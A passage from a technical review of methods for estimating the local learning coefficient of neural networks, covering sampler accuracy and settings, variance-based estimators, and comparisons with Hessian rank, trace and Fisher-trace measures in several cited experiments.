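Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried RMSProp-SGLD and SGLD on a small transformer language model with four attention layers. They estimated the refined LLC of one attention head, which counts only that head's weights, at checkpoints throughout training. The curves for different step sizes largely agreed with RMSProp-SGLD but not with SGLD. RMSProp-SGLD is therefore more consistent here, but we can't tell whether it is more accurate, because nobody knows the true value for the attention head.

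The error also depended on how degenerate the solution was. In the tests with up to 10,000 weights, SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic solutions but too low at special ones, and a larger step size mostly caused more numerical failures. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD gave estimates that were systematically too high at generic solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall at this size, so the advantage of RMSProp-SGLD in large networks comes only from special solutions.

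Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy, so the benchmark does not test samplers near points where λ is less than half the codimension, such as the origin for the loss w₁²w₂⁴.

### Missing guarantees of convergence

No known theorem shows that any of these samplers should recover the LLC. According to *From Global to Local*, existing proofs that SGLD converges assume a limit on how fast the gradient of the log posterior grows, typically a linear rate. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when there are two or more layers. Worse, the basic Langevin algorithm, which is SGLD with exact gradients, provably diverges under such growth.

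The loss w⁴ shows why this need not ruin an estimate. Ignoring the noise and the weak pull towards zero, one step changes w to

w (1 − 2εnβw²)

If |w| is greater than 1/√(εnβ), the step overshoots zero and leaves the weight further away than before, and the next step overshoots by even more. With a step size of 2×10⁻⁵ and nβ = 8,686, this happens beyond |w| = 2.4. But the typical distance from zero under the target distribution is less than 0.1, so the chain would have to run for an extremely long time before the noise carried it that far. A finite chain can therefore sample well near w* even if the algorithm has no sensible long-run behaviour. It is unknown whether this explanation holds for millions of weights, and Hitchcock and Hoogland consider what confines the chains in practice a central open question.

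### Sensitivity to the sampler settings

Settings matter most when there is no exact value to tune them against. The quadratic approximation gives a rough idea of how much published estimates differ in what they count. Taking both γ and the length of the chain into account, a direction contributes half its full value once its curvature reaches

- about 0.04 in an experiment by Lau and colleagues on a network that classifies MNIST digits,
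- about 0.25 in their ResNet18 experiments that varied the learning rate,
- about 0.4 in the modular addition experiments of Cullen and colleagues.

A direction with a curvature of 0.1 would count mostly as a parameter in the first experiment and mostly as a flat direction in the other two, so comparing the absolute numbers makes little sense.

Cullen and colleagues accept this limitation. They kept the sampler settings fixed, treated the LLC values as meaningful only up to an unknown scale factor, and tested whether the estimates grew as their formula predicts. For a network with squaring units, the formula predicts that the LLC rises linearly with the number of hidden units and with the modulus p, and the estimates did.

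This is one of the few checks on a nonlinear network, but the line should not extend indefinitely. With p = 53, their training set has about 1,124 examples with 53 outputs each, or roughly 59,600 numbers. The sampler uses only the training loss, which cannot determine more parameters than that. The formula exceeds this limit at about 377 hidden units, and their standard network has 1,024. For networks that wide, a straight line would confirm that the estimates grow with size, but not that the formula is right.

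The scale of the weights also affects the estimate, even though the LLC itself does not depend on it. If rescaling a network makes a direction with curvature 0.01 ten times longer, the curvature falls to 0.0001. With γ = 1 and nβ = 8,686, the direction's contribution to 2λ̂ then falls from 0.99 to 0.46. Furman and Lau tested rescaling on small ReLU networks, multiplying one layer and dividing the next by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates stayed the same. However, they had set each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling. The experiment therefore shows that the estimate can be unaffected by rescaling, but it may still change in an ordinary run, where the information needed to match the step sizes is not available.

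### Checkpoints that are not minima

During training, the slope of the loss at the current weights can make λ̂ far too low or even negative. When Furman and Lau followed linear networks through training, they avoided this by replacing the labels at each checkpoint with the network's own outputs. The current weights then fit the data perfectly, so they are a global minimum of the loss and the slope there is zero.

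One test used networks with five inputs and five outputs, trained from very small weights. Such a network first learns a matrix of rank 1 and then adds one rank at a time. The estimate rose each time the loss dropped, as it should, because a matrix of higher rank takes more parameters to represent. The sampling chains had only 100 steps of size 10⁻⁶, so the size of each rise is less trustworthy than its timing. The remedy also changes what the estimate measures, which is now the number of parameters the network needs to compute its current function, even if that function is unrelated to the real labels.

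### Nonlinear networks with no known answer

Furman and Lau say that success on linear networks does not establish accuracy on nonlinear ones, and that a direct test will require new mathematics. Researchers have instead checked whether repeated estimates agree. Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1.86 million weights on MNIST 80 times. The learning coefficient estimates were all around 1,000, which corresponds to an effective parameter count of about 2,000. Ten training runs of a small transformer with 3.4 million weights also gave very similar estimates, which were a tiny fraction of the number of weights.

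Agreement of this kind shows that the estimator is repeatable, but it is little evidence of accuracy, because every run shares the same settings and therefore the same bias. For example, *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* studies a network that approximates the solution of a heat equation and has a stated 20,601 parameters. A full-gradient sampler, which avoids minibatch noise, gave λ̂ ≈ 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and random starting point.

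But this estimate depends on an assumed noise level σ, because the loss is the squared error in the equation divided by 2σ². The reported value uses σ = 1, although the network's typical error was only about 0.004. Reducing σ to 0.1, which is equivalent to multiplying nβ by 100, gave slightly higher estimates. At σ = 0.01, many estimates were negative. An effective parameter count of 19 may be right at a resolution as coarse as σ = 1, but the close agreement between runs does not show that it is right in the limit of small errors.

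### Estimating λ from the variance of the loss

The usual estimator subtracts the loss at the trained weights, which causes trouble when those weights are not a minimum. Another estimator avoids the subtraction. Near a minimum, the excess loss of the sampled weights approximately follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ) and variance λ/(nβ)². Solving the second expression for λ gives

λ̂ = (nβ)² Var[Lₙ(w)]

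Adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance, so this estimator does not need Lₙ(w*). Toru Imai proposed it in 2019 and proved that it converges to λ under the standard assumptions of singular learning theory.

The formula has a counterpart in physics. If the total loss nLₙ is a system's energy and 1/β is its temperature, the average energy above the minimum is λ/β. Raising the temperature by one unit therefore adds λ units of energy, so λ is the heat capacity, as Furman and Lau point out. Physicists also measure heat capacity from how much the energy fluctuates.

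The variance estimator undercounts nearly flat directions even more than the usual estimator does. In the quadratic approximation, a direction that contributes a fraction f to the usual estimate of 2λ contributes only f² to the variance estimate. For the example with curvatures 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, the usual estimate is 2.46 and the variance estimate is 2.19, while the true count is 4. Slopes cause errors in both estimates. Cai shows that for a loss that is a pure slope, the two estimates have the same size but opposite signs, so a slope that makes the usual estimate negative makes the variance estimate too high.

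Minibatches cause a more serious error. The loss on a minibatch varies from batch to batch even if the weights stay the same, and the estimator multiplies this extra variance by (nβ)². Cai proposed a correction in 2026. At each sampled setting of the weights, it computes the loss on several fresh minibatches. The spread among these losses can only come from the choice of batch, so it measures the noise. If there are N batches per setting, and s² is the average variance within a setting, the corrected estimate is

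λ̂ = (nβ)² ( variance of the N-batch averages − s²/N )

Cai proved that for any given chain of weights, the correction is right on average. It does not correct errors in the chain itself.

Cai tested the correction on two toy losses, u² and u²v², both with λ = 1/2. He added noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each evaluation and averaged 64 evaluations per setting. With nβ = 10,000, even this little noise adds 6.25 to the estimate. The correction reduced the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58 for u² and from 6.68 to 0.43 for u²v². Cai calculated that sampling without evaluation noise would give about 0.55 and 0.42, so most of the remaining gap from 1/2 comes from the finite step size and the slow convergence at a crossing point.

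The learning capacity of Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, which they introduced in 2023, is based on the number of training examples rather than on fluctuations. The expected loss of a Bayesian predictor exceeds the best achievable loss by about λ/n. If G(n) is the expected loss after n examples, then

−n² dG/dn ≈ λ

so the rate at which the loss falls as the dataset grows also reveals λ. Lau and colleagues describe the learning capacity as a version of the learning coefficient for finite n. It levels off when n is very small and again when n is very large, with a sharp transition in between. That makes it useful for asking how many parameters a dataset of a given size can determine. But it describes a class of models, not one set of trained weights, so it cannot replace the LLC for comparing checkpoints.

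### Whether the order of the estimates can be trusted

The estimator misses nearly flat directions, and networks differ in how many they have, so the estimates are not all too low by the same factor. Many researchers defend the LLC by saying that they only need to know which of two networks has the higher value, or whether the value rose during training, but an uneven error can make these comparisons wrong too.

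Suppose network A has 100 directions with curvature 1, and network B has 80 with curvature 1 and 70 with curvature 10⁻⁶. All other directions are exactly flat, so the true effective parameter counts are 100 for A and 150 for B. With γ = 1 and nβ = 8,686, the estimates are 100 for A and 81 for B even with perfect sampling, so A wrongly appears to have more effective parameters than B.

For the benchmark in *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland checked whether the estimates for each pair of linear networks came in the same order as the exact values. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD again did well over the widest range of step sizes in the larger networks. They also ordered pairs correctly at step sizes too small for accurate estimates. This supports the defence, because it shows that estimates can be in the right order even when their values are wrong.

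But most of these comparisons were easy. In the class with about 10 million weights, widths range from 500 to 2,000. For a given depth and ratio of rank to width, λ grows with the square of the width, so the true values can differ by a factor of 16. A researcher following one network through training may need to detect a change of only a few percent.

SGLD's estimates were too low at the most degenerate solutions, while RMSProp-SGLD's were too high at the less degenerate ones. If the same errors occur during training, the estimates from both samplers would correctly fall when a network moves to a more degenerate solution, but they would fall by too much.

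Cai's MNIST experiment is closer to how people use the LLC. Cai applied five estimators to the same checkpoints of the five classifiers. Three of them subtract a reference loss from the average loss. The reference is either the loss at the checkpoint (the usual choice), the lowest loss along the chain, or the lowest loss along the chain at the end of training. The other two are the variance estimator and a version of it corrected for minibatch noise. The table shows averages over the five classifiers.

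| Estimator | After 1 pass through the data | After 40 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss minus checkpoint loss | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss minus lowest loss on the chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Average loss minus lowest loss at the end of training | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

Between 40 and 100 passes, two estimators rise and three fall. The uncorrected variance falls because it includes minibatch noise, which makes up 77.5% of it at 40 passes and then decreases. The corrected variance rises in all five networks. The other disagreements come from the choice of reference loss. For example, the third estimator falls partly because the training loss falls.

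Changing the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint can also reverse a trend. Cai repeated the comparison with the width of the Gaussian at half, twice and four times its original value. From the narrowest width to the widest, the uncorrected variance changed by −346, −242, −8 and +76 between 40 and 100 passes, while the corrected variance rose on average by 6, 48, 101 and 53. But the corrected variance no longer rose when Cai removed the linear part of the loss, so the rise may reflect the slope at the checkpoints more than their degeneracy.

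The order of two estimates is therefore most credible when both networks are near a minimum, the gap between the estimates is much larger than the differences between chains, and the order stays the same for several values of γ and several step sizes. Using the same settings for both networks is necessary but not sufficient, as networks A and B show.

### Regularisation and compression as indirect checks

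Without exact values, researchers can still ask whether the LLC changes in the way that theory or experience would suggest. Lau and colleagues did this for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Large learning rates, small batches and high momentum tend to improve a network's accuracy on new data although nothing in the loss function asks for it, an effect called implicit regularisation. They varied one of these settings at a time:

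- the learning rate, from 0.005 to 0.2,
- the batch size, from 16 to 1,024,
- the momentum, from 0 to 0.9.

Each version was trained five times. Stronger regularisation consistently went with a lower LLC and higher test accuracy. The training loss could not have distinguished most of the runs, because it reached zero in them. The experiments on learning rate and batch size gave similar results when repeated with a momentum of 0.9.

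The pattern is consistent with these settings favouring networks with fewer effective parameters, but the experiment cannot distinguish this from another explanation. The short chains in this experiment mostly registered directions with a curvature above about 0.25. A high learning rate makes it hard for SGD to settle where the loss curves sharply, so it could lower the estimate by reducing the curvature of some directions without making any of them exactly flat.

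They also tested explicit regularisation by adding a penalty α‖w‖² to the training loss. Stronger penalties again went with lower estimates. This result is weaker evidence, because the sampler used the loss without the penalty. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the ordinary loss has a gradient of −2αw, and a nonzero gradient lowers the estimate λ̂. With α = 0.01 and a weight vector of length 10, the gradient would have size 0.2. With the sampler settings in this experiment, that could lower the estimate by about 40 even if the degeneracy did not change.

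A more targeted check used entropy-SGD, a training method designed to minimise the local free energy instead of the loss alone. The LLC is the coefficient of log n in the free energy, so networks trained this way should have a lower LLC than those trained with ordinary SGD. Lau and colleagues trained the MNIST network 80 times with each method and found that the estimates were lower with entropy-SGD. The check is not fully independent, because both entropy-SGD and the estimator use the loss in a Gaussian neighbourhood of the weights.

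Compression provides a check on LLC estimates that doesn't involve sampling near the weights. Urdshals and colleagues compressed Pythia language models by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and by factorisation, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. LLC estimates correlated closely with how far the models could be compressed, and in some cases the relation was linear. This agrees with their rough argument that, for a given tolerance, the number of bits needed per weight is proportional to λ/d.

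The correlation supports the estimates' relative values rather than their absolute ones, because a linear relation would also appear if every estimate were too low by the same factor. Checkpoints from the same training run are also not independent observations, and any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, whether or not one explains the other. Cases in which the LLC falls during training while the network becomes easier to compress would be more informative.

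## Comparison with Hessian rank and Hessian trace

Older measures of the loss near a trained network come from the Hessian and need no sampling of the weights. The Hessian's eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d are the curvatures of the loss along d perpendicular directions, and none of them is negative at a minimum. But the Hessian contains only second derivatives, so an exactly flat direction and one in which the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance both have an eigenvalue of zero, while the LLC differs between the two cases.

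### What each Hessian measure counts

The table applies five measures to the earlier example with curvatures 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning at a minimum | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Number of hᵢ above zero | Number of curved directions | 4 |
| Trace | Σ hᵢ | Total curvature | 1.01 |
| Largest eigenvalue | max hᵢ | Curvature in the sharpest direction | 1 |
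| Log-determinant | Σ log hᵢ | How small the low-loss ellipsoid is, on a log scale | −27.6 |
| MacKay's effective number of parameters | Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α) | Directions that the data determine more strongly than the prior | 2.46 at α = 0.000115 |

The rank counts a curvature of one millionth the same as a curvature of 1, while the sharpest direction alone contributes 99% of the trace. The log-determinant is the curvature term in the Laplace approximation, and a single exactly flat direction makes it minus infinity. Lau and colleagues point out that some papers nevertheless used it in 2018 to measure how flat a network's minimum is. One of those papers ended by calling for a better measure for minima with singular Hessians.

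MacKay's count comes from Bayesian models with a Gaussian prior on the weights. The prior and the data both narrow the posterior, and h/(h + α) is the data's share of the narrowing in a direction with curvature h. Here α is the strength of the prior divided by the number of examples. In the LLC estimator, the Gaussian pull towards w* takes the place of the prior. Setting α = γ/(nβ) in MacKay's formula gives

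Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α) = Σ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ) = 2λ̂

where the last step uses the quadratic-case formula for λ̂. If the loss is exactly quadratic, sampling therefore yields nothing that the eigenvalues would not. The two numbers differ only when the loss has other terms, when the weights are not at a minimum, or when the sampler makes errors.

As α approaches zero, MacKay's count rises to the rank and never exceeds it, but the effective parameter count 2λ can be well above the rank.

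### Bounds on the LLC from the rank

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proved that the Hessian rank is at most 2λ at any local minimum of an analytic population loss. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) had sketched the argument in a footnote. The argument separates the quadratic directions from the remaining ones, which also gives an upper bound on λ.

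Let r be the rank of the Hessian at w*, and let K be the excess loss. A result called the splitting lemma provides new coordinates near w*, namely r coordinates u and d − r coordinates v, in which

K = u₁² + … + u_r² + R(v)

The remainder R(v) is the lowest excess loss that can be reached by varying u while v stays fixed. It is never negative, and its value, first derivatives and second derivatives are all zero at w*.

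The change of coordinates is smooth in both directions, so it leaves λ unchanged. The terms in u and v involve separate coordinates, so their learning coefficients add up. Each of the r squares contributes 1/2:

λ = r/2 + λ_R

Since λ_R, the coefficient of the remainder, cannot be negative, λ ≥ r/2.

For the upper bound, note that R has no cubic terms either. A cubic term changes sign when v moves to the opposite side of w*, and close to w* it would outweigh the higher-order terms and make R negative on one side. So near w*, R is at most C‖v‖⁴ for some constant C, if v is measured from w*. Replacing R with this larger function can only shrink the set of weights within tolerance, so it cannot lower the exponent. The set where C‖v‖⁴ < ε is a ball in d − r dimensions with a radius proportional to ε^(1/4), and its volume is proportional to ε^((d−r)/4). Hence λ_R ≤ (d − r)/4, and

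r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4

The effective parameter count 2λ is therefore at least the rank and at most halfway between the rank and the number of weights.

The lower bound is exact when R is zero throughout a neighbourhood of w*. The best weights then form a smooth surface, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction off it. Lau and colleagues call such models minimally singular, and for them the rank alone determines the learning coefficient. The upper bound is exact when, for example, the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance in all remaining directions.

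For the loss (w₁w₂)² at the origin, the Hessian is zero, so r = 0 and the bounds on λ are 0 and 1/2. The true λ is the upper bound, 1/2, so the effective parameter count is 1 although the rank is 0. The Hessian is also zero at the origin for the loss (w₁² + w₂²)⁴, where λ = 1/4, and for a constant loss, where λ = 0.

The upper bound is not very informative for large networks, because with a million weights it is at least 250,000 whatever the rank. The lower bound is more useful in principle, but computing it requires knowing which small eigenvalues are really above zero.

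### One function, three solutions

The network with two 10×10 matrices shows how far the measures can disagree. Its target T has rank 2. Take half the squared error as the loss, and let the inputs be uncorrelated with mean square 1. At a perfect solution where both matrices are diagonal, the Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of the form

(entry i of W₂)² + (entry j of W₁)²

for i and j from 1 to 10, and another 100 that are zero. This makes the Hessian measures easy to calculate by hand for three of the solutions discussed earlier.

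| Solution | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Rank | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both matrices have rank 6 | 2 | 120 | 84 | 84 |
| W₂ is the identity and W₁ = T | 2 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| W₁ = W₂ = T | 2 | 40 | 36 | 84 |

All three solutions compute the same function. The Hessian trace is 120 for both the solution with two rank-6 matrices and the one with the identity matrix, although a Bayesian posterior strongly favours the rank-6 solution at large n. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is the same for all three.

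The rank is correct for the two solutions with a trace of 120 but not for W₁ = W₂ = T. Near this solution, a small change to the weights alters the first two rows and first two columns of the product to first order, which gives 36 quadratic directions. After a change of coordinates, the remaining 8×8 block is a product of two 8×8 matrices that are both zero at the solution, so its squared error is of fourth order. Muta and Imaizumi's formula for such points gives 36 + 48 = 84, so more than half of the effective parameter count comes from terms that do not appear in the Hessian.

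The rank can therefore put two solutions in the wrong order. Muta and Imaizumi calculated the eigenvalues for a smaller network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, whose target has rank 1. Two of its solutions have λ = 7, but their Hessians have ranks 14 and 12. The rank makes the second solution look simpler, even though both have the same λ.

### Why the trace depends on the scale of the weights

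Rescaling can change the trace without changing either the network's function or its LLC. Consider the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever the two weights multiply to 1. At the point (a, 1/a), the Hessian has the rows (2/a², 2) and (2, 2a²), so

trace = 2a² + 2/a²

The trace is 4 when a = 1 and about 200 when a = 10. At both points, the rank is 1, λ is 1/2, and the network computes the same line. The trace grows without bound as a increases. Dinh and colleagues made this objection to flatness measures in 2017, and Muta and Imaizumi credit them with showing that a change of parameters can alter flatness arbitrarily.

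At a minimum, the Hessian's rank does not depend on how the weights are parametrized. If the old weights are a smooth function of the new ones with invertible Jacobian J, the Hessian H becomes JᵀHJ, which has the same rank. Where the gradient is nonzero, the new Hessian has another term that combines the gradient with the second derivatives of the change of coordinates. Even the rank can then depend on the parametrization, which matters for checkpoints in the middle of training. LLC estimates can also change under rescaling.

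The trace also has a simple interpretation in terms of noise. Add an independent Gaussian error ξ with standard deviation σ to every weight at a minimum. To second order, the loss rises by ½ξᵀHξ. The errors in different weights are independent, so only the diagonal of H survives averaging:

E[L(w* + ξ)] − L(w*) ≈ ½σ² · trace(H)

Measures of this kind appear in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of randomly perturbed networks. Lau and colleagues note that the LLC estimator resembles them, since it also averages a rise in loss over perturbed weights. But the Gaussian noise in those measures moves the weights equally far in every direction, so the sharp directions dominate the result. The LLC sampler moves further in directions where the loss is flatter, and each well-determined quadratic direction contributes one half to λ̂ however sharp it is.

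This difference disappears when the pull is strong. If γ is much larger than nβh in every direction, the quadratic-case formula becomes

2λ̂ ≈ (nβ/γ) · trace(H)

The estimate is then a rescaled trace and depends on the scale of the weights as the trace does. Very short chains have the same effect. An experiment that compares the LLC with the trace is informative only if its sampler settings avoid this.

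### Hessian statistics in a regression transformer

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on in-context linear regression. Each input contains several examples of an unknown linear rule, and the network has to predict the next output. The paper used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into five stages, labelled LR1 to LR5. It also computed the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues at checkpoints, using the PyHessian library and a batch of 1,024 samples.

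The Hessian statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries. They did not even move consistently with the LLC:

- Early in stage LR2, the LLC and the curvature both rose.
- From about step 20,000, the curvature fell while the LLC went on rising.
- Early in stage LR3, both fell.
- From about step 120,000, the curvature rose again.

The boundaries came from the LLC, so the comparison somewhat favored it. But two of them, LR1–LR2 and LR2–LR3, are also clearly visible in the loss curve. The Hessian statistics did not show at least one of these, which is a more serious failure than disagreeing only with the LLC.

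Hoogland and colleagues explain the result by saying that the sharpest directions dominate the trace and the largest eigenvalues, which hides finer changes in degeneracy. Their sampler settings suggest that the result may have little to do with terms beyond second order. They give the loss gradient and the pull equal coefficients (γ = nβ), so in the quadratic approximation a direction with curvature 1 adds 0.5 to 2λ̂. A direction with curvature 100 would add 100 to the trace but only 0.99 to 2λ̂, while one with curvature 0.01 would add about 0.01 to both.

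The two curves could therefore diverge just because the LLC estimate caps how much each sharp direction contributes. MacKay's count with α = 1 has the same cap but uses only the Hessian. If that count had shown all four boundaries, the cap would explain the divergence; if not, higher-order terms or the slope at the checkpoints would be more likely causes. The published comparison includes only the trace and the largest eigenvalues, so it shows that these two are poor substitutes for the LLC in this network, but not that every Hessian measure is.

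Hoogland and colleagues also argue that the LLC scales better, because the compute it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, d, while the full Hessian has d² entries. This is true of the full matrix, but the trace and the largest eigenvalue can be estimated without computing the full matrix. Their LLC estimates took up to 72 CPU-hours per training run.

### Trace, Fisher trace and approximate rank in a language model

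Wang and colleagues made a wider comparison on a small language model, a transformer with two attention layers and no other hidden layers. They estimated the trace with Hutchinson's method, which uses random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability:

trace(H) = E[vᵀHv]

The formula holds because each vᵢ² is 1 and the products vᵢvⱼ of different entries average to zero. Software can compute Hv without storing H, in a small multiple of the time needed to compute one gradient. Wang and colleagues used 100 data samples and 50 random vectors per checkpoint. Using fewer samples or vectors made the trace estimates noisier but changed little else, whereas the LLC estimates needed careful tuning. The two methods took a similar amount of compute overall.

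The trace did better here than in the regression transformer. Its curve showed the boundaries between stages LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but not the one between LM2 and LM3. After LM4 the trace kept rising, while the LLC mostly levelled off. Because the trace depends on the scale of the weights, its late rise could mean either that the network was using more parameters or that the same number of directions became sharper.

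Wang and colleagues also calculated the trace for each attention head, with all other weights fixed, and compared it with the head's refined LLC. The trace curves partly separated heads with different functions in the first layer, but the grouping was less clear in the second. One of the two induction heads there, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, had a trace curve much like those of heads that memorise common word sequences. The curves were also unstable, and it was often impossible to tell whether a peak was real. The trace was even noisier on computer code than on general text, and it showed few of the stage boundaries. Wang and colleagues call the result on code inconclusive because some earlier runs that used less computation had been less noisy.

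The trace of the Fisher information gave a similarly shaped but noisier curve. The Fisher information equals the Hessian when the data come from the model itself, so Wang and colleagues had the model generate text at every checkpoint and estimated the Hessian trace on that text, with 30 samples and 5 random vectors. The noise comes partly from drawing new text each time. Unlike the Hessian, the Fisher information never has negative eigenvalues, so negative curvatures can't cancel positive ones in its trace when the network is not at a minimum.

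Their third measure, the approximate rank, counts the eigenvalues above a threshold. They used a polynomial p of degree 100 to approximate the step function that is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, then estimated the trace of p(H) with Hutchinson's method. This takes many Hessian-vector products for each random vector, so they used only three data samples and one random vector.

The main difficulty was the threshold. The eigenvalues had no obvious gap, and their range changed greatly during training. Wang and colleagues tried two rules:

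- With a fixed threshold of 500, the curve looked somewhat like the trace but barely changed early in training.
- With a threshold of 7% of the largest eigenvalue, the curve had no clear interpretation.

"Estimating the Effective Parameter Count of Trained Neural Networks with Learning Coefficients" treats the rank result as inconclusive because it was unclear whether the method measured the rank accurately. There is reason to think it did not. The largest eigenvalue in the whole run was about 5,000, so a threshold of 500 excluded every direction with less than a tenth of that curvature. The result is a count of exceptionally sharp directions, and the inequality between the rank and 2λ does not predict how that count should behave. The experiment is evidence that the rank is hard to measure, but it does not show how the true rank changes.

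Wang and colleagues see some value in the partial agreement between the trace and the LLC. The trace uses second derivatives at one point, while the LLC estimator uses first derivatives at many nearby points, so the two are less likely to share errors. This is a fair argument about numerical errors, but with a strong pull towards the trained parameters or with short chains, the LLC estimate tends towards a rescaled trace, so some agreement would follow from the algebra.

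### Estimating a bound that the estimator can miss

Muta and Imaizumi tested their inequality on small networks that always output zero, with one to five hidden layers. For networks that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the estimated 2λ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. For ReLU networks, the results did not clearly support the inequality. The theorem does not cover these networks because their loss is not analytic.

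They found the exact rank hard to determine because the eigenvalues decayed gradually towards zero. They suggest using 2λ̂ as a guide to how many eigenvalues to treat as nonzero. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but although the rank is at most 2λ, it may exceed 2λ̂ because the estimate undercounts nearly flat directions. With their settings, a direction contributes less than half its full amount if its curvature is below about 0.007.

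### Advantages of the Hessian measures

Despite these problems, the trace has a clearer numerical meaning than an LLC estimate. If a network's trace is 120, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every weight raises the loss by about 0.006, and one can check this by adding the noise. One can also test a prediction based on the largest eigenvalue. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, gradient descent with step size s multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − sh at each step, so it diverges when sh exceeds 2. A sampled LLC has no comparably direct check in a large network.

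The error in Hutchinson's method is also easy to control. Its estimate of the trace is unbiased for the chosen data, and using more random vectors reduces the noise. A longer SGLD chain also reduces sampling noise, but not the bias from the step size or from the pull towards w*.

The Hessian rank can even be the sharper measure for some theoretical purposes. Muta and Imaizumi prove a bound on the local covering number, which is the number of representative functions needed to approximate all the losses that nearby weights produce. For weights within a small distance δ of a perfect solution w₀ and an allowed error τ, the bound is

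covering number ≤ (1 + 2L/(τ − ρ))^(2λ(w₀))

where L is a constant and ρ is proportional to δ². The bound holds only for τ > ρ and depends on the number of weights only through λ, L and ρ. But the proof first derives it with the rank in the exponent, and then replaces the rank with 2λ because the rank is never larger. At W₁ = W₂ = T, the rank would give an exponent of 36 instead of 84. The directions of higher order do not disappear in this calculation. Close to the solution, they change the loss by an amount of order δ², which the bound allows for in ρ.

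From the covering number, Muta and Imaizumi derive a limit on the gap between training loss and population loss near w₀. With high probability, the gap is at most

96 √(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η

where B is the largest loss on any example, C is a constant and η is a margin that sets the probability. This extends the LLC's connection with generalisation to weights found by any training method, not just to Bayesian averages. The numerical guarantee is weak, however. If L and B are both 1 and 2λ is 84, the square-root term alone exceeds the largest possible loss until n reaches about 774,000. With the rank of 36 in place of 2λ, it takes about 332,000 examples. The extra term Cδ² does not shrink as the dataset grows.

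Fine-tuning provides a practical example of how cheap the trace can be. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, estimated the Fisher trace of language models without any second derivatives, using the identity

trace(I(w)) = E[ ‖∇ log p(y|x,w)‖² ]

"Estimating the Effective Parameter Count of Trained Neural Networks with Learning Coefficients" estimates the Hessian trace by sampling a token from the model, calculating the gradient of its log-probability, and squaring the gradient's length. At a well-fitted minimum, this squared length averages to the Hessian trace. One estimate used 64 such gradients, whereas each sampling chain in the ResNet18 experiments used millions of images.

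Because the trace can be estimated with little compute, O'Neill and colleagues could test it on 224 fine-tuning runs of two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, across four commercial tasks. They varied the learning rate and batch size, and either trained all the weights or added small trainable matrices (a method called LoRA). They asked whether flatter solutions did better on the task among runs with similar validation loss.

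Validation loss ranked the runs well within each combination of model and training method, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The Hessian trace added no reliable information beyond that, and its correlation with quality was positive for full fine-tuning of Llama. Among pairs of runs whose losses differed by less than 0.01, the flatter run scored higher in 57% to 77% of cases, depending on the group, so flatness may have a weak effect.

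An earlier calibration on nine models before fine-tuning shows that a raw Hessian trace can be misleading. The trace per weight had a correlation of −0.90 with task quality, compared with −0.35 for test loss. But it also had a correlation of −0.95 with model size, and after adjusting for size, its correlation with task quality was only about −0.15.

The trace was more informative about what the models retained from before fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues scored eight checkpoints, one for each combination of two optimisers and four datasets, on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. Checkpoints with a lower trace tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.71, compared with −0.36 for validation loss. The optimiser Muon gave flatter solutions and higher scores than the standard AdamW on all four datasets. However, eight checkpoints is a small sample, and the two optimisers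 may differ in other ways that affect both the trace and the score. The study did not estimate the LLC, so it does not show whether the LLC would have done better.

In the fine-tuning runs, higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered the Fisher trace, strongly for full fine-tuning and weakly for LoRA. The same changes were earlier found to lower the LLC of ResNet18. The Fisher trace results make it more plausible that part of that reduction came from gentler curvature in some directions rather than from additional exactly flat ones.

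### Choosing a measure

The trace is the natural measure of how much equal random errors in all the weights would damage a network. It is also suitable for screening hundreds of similar runs, as O'Neill and colleagues did, provided the models have the same size and architecture. The largest eigenvalue is more relevant for choosing a learning rate, since one sharp direction is enough to make training unstable.

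Neither number can replace d in the free energy. Replacing d requires the LLC, or the rank if there is good reason to believe that the best weights form a smooth surface and the loss grows quadratically away from it. Even then, using the rank requires deciding which small eigenvalues count as zero. MacKay's count is often a better practical choice than a hard threshold because it makes the cutoff explicit and gradual.

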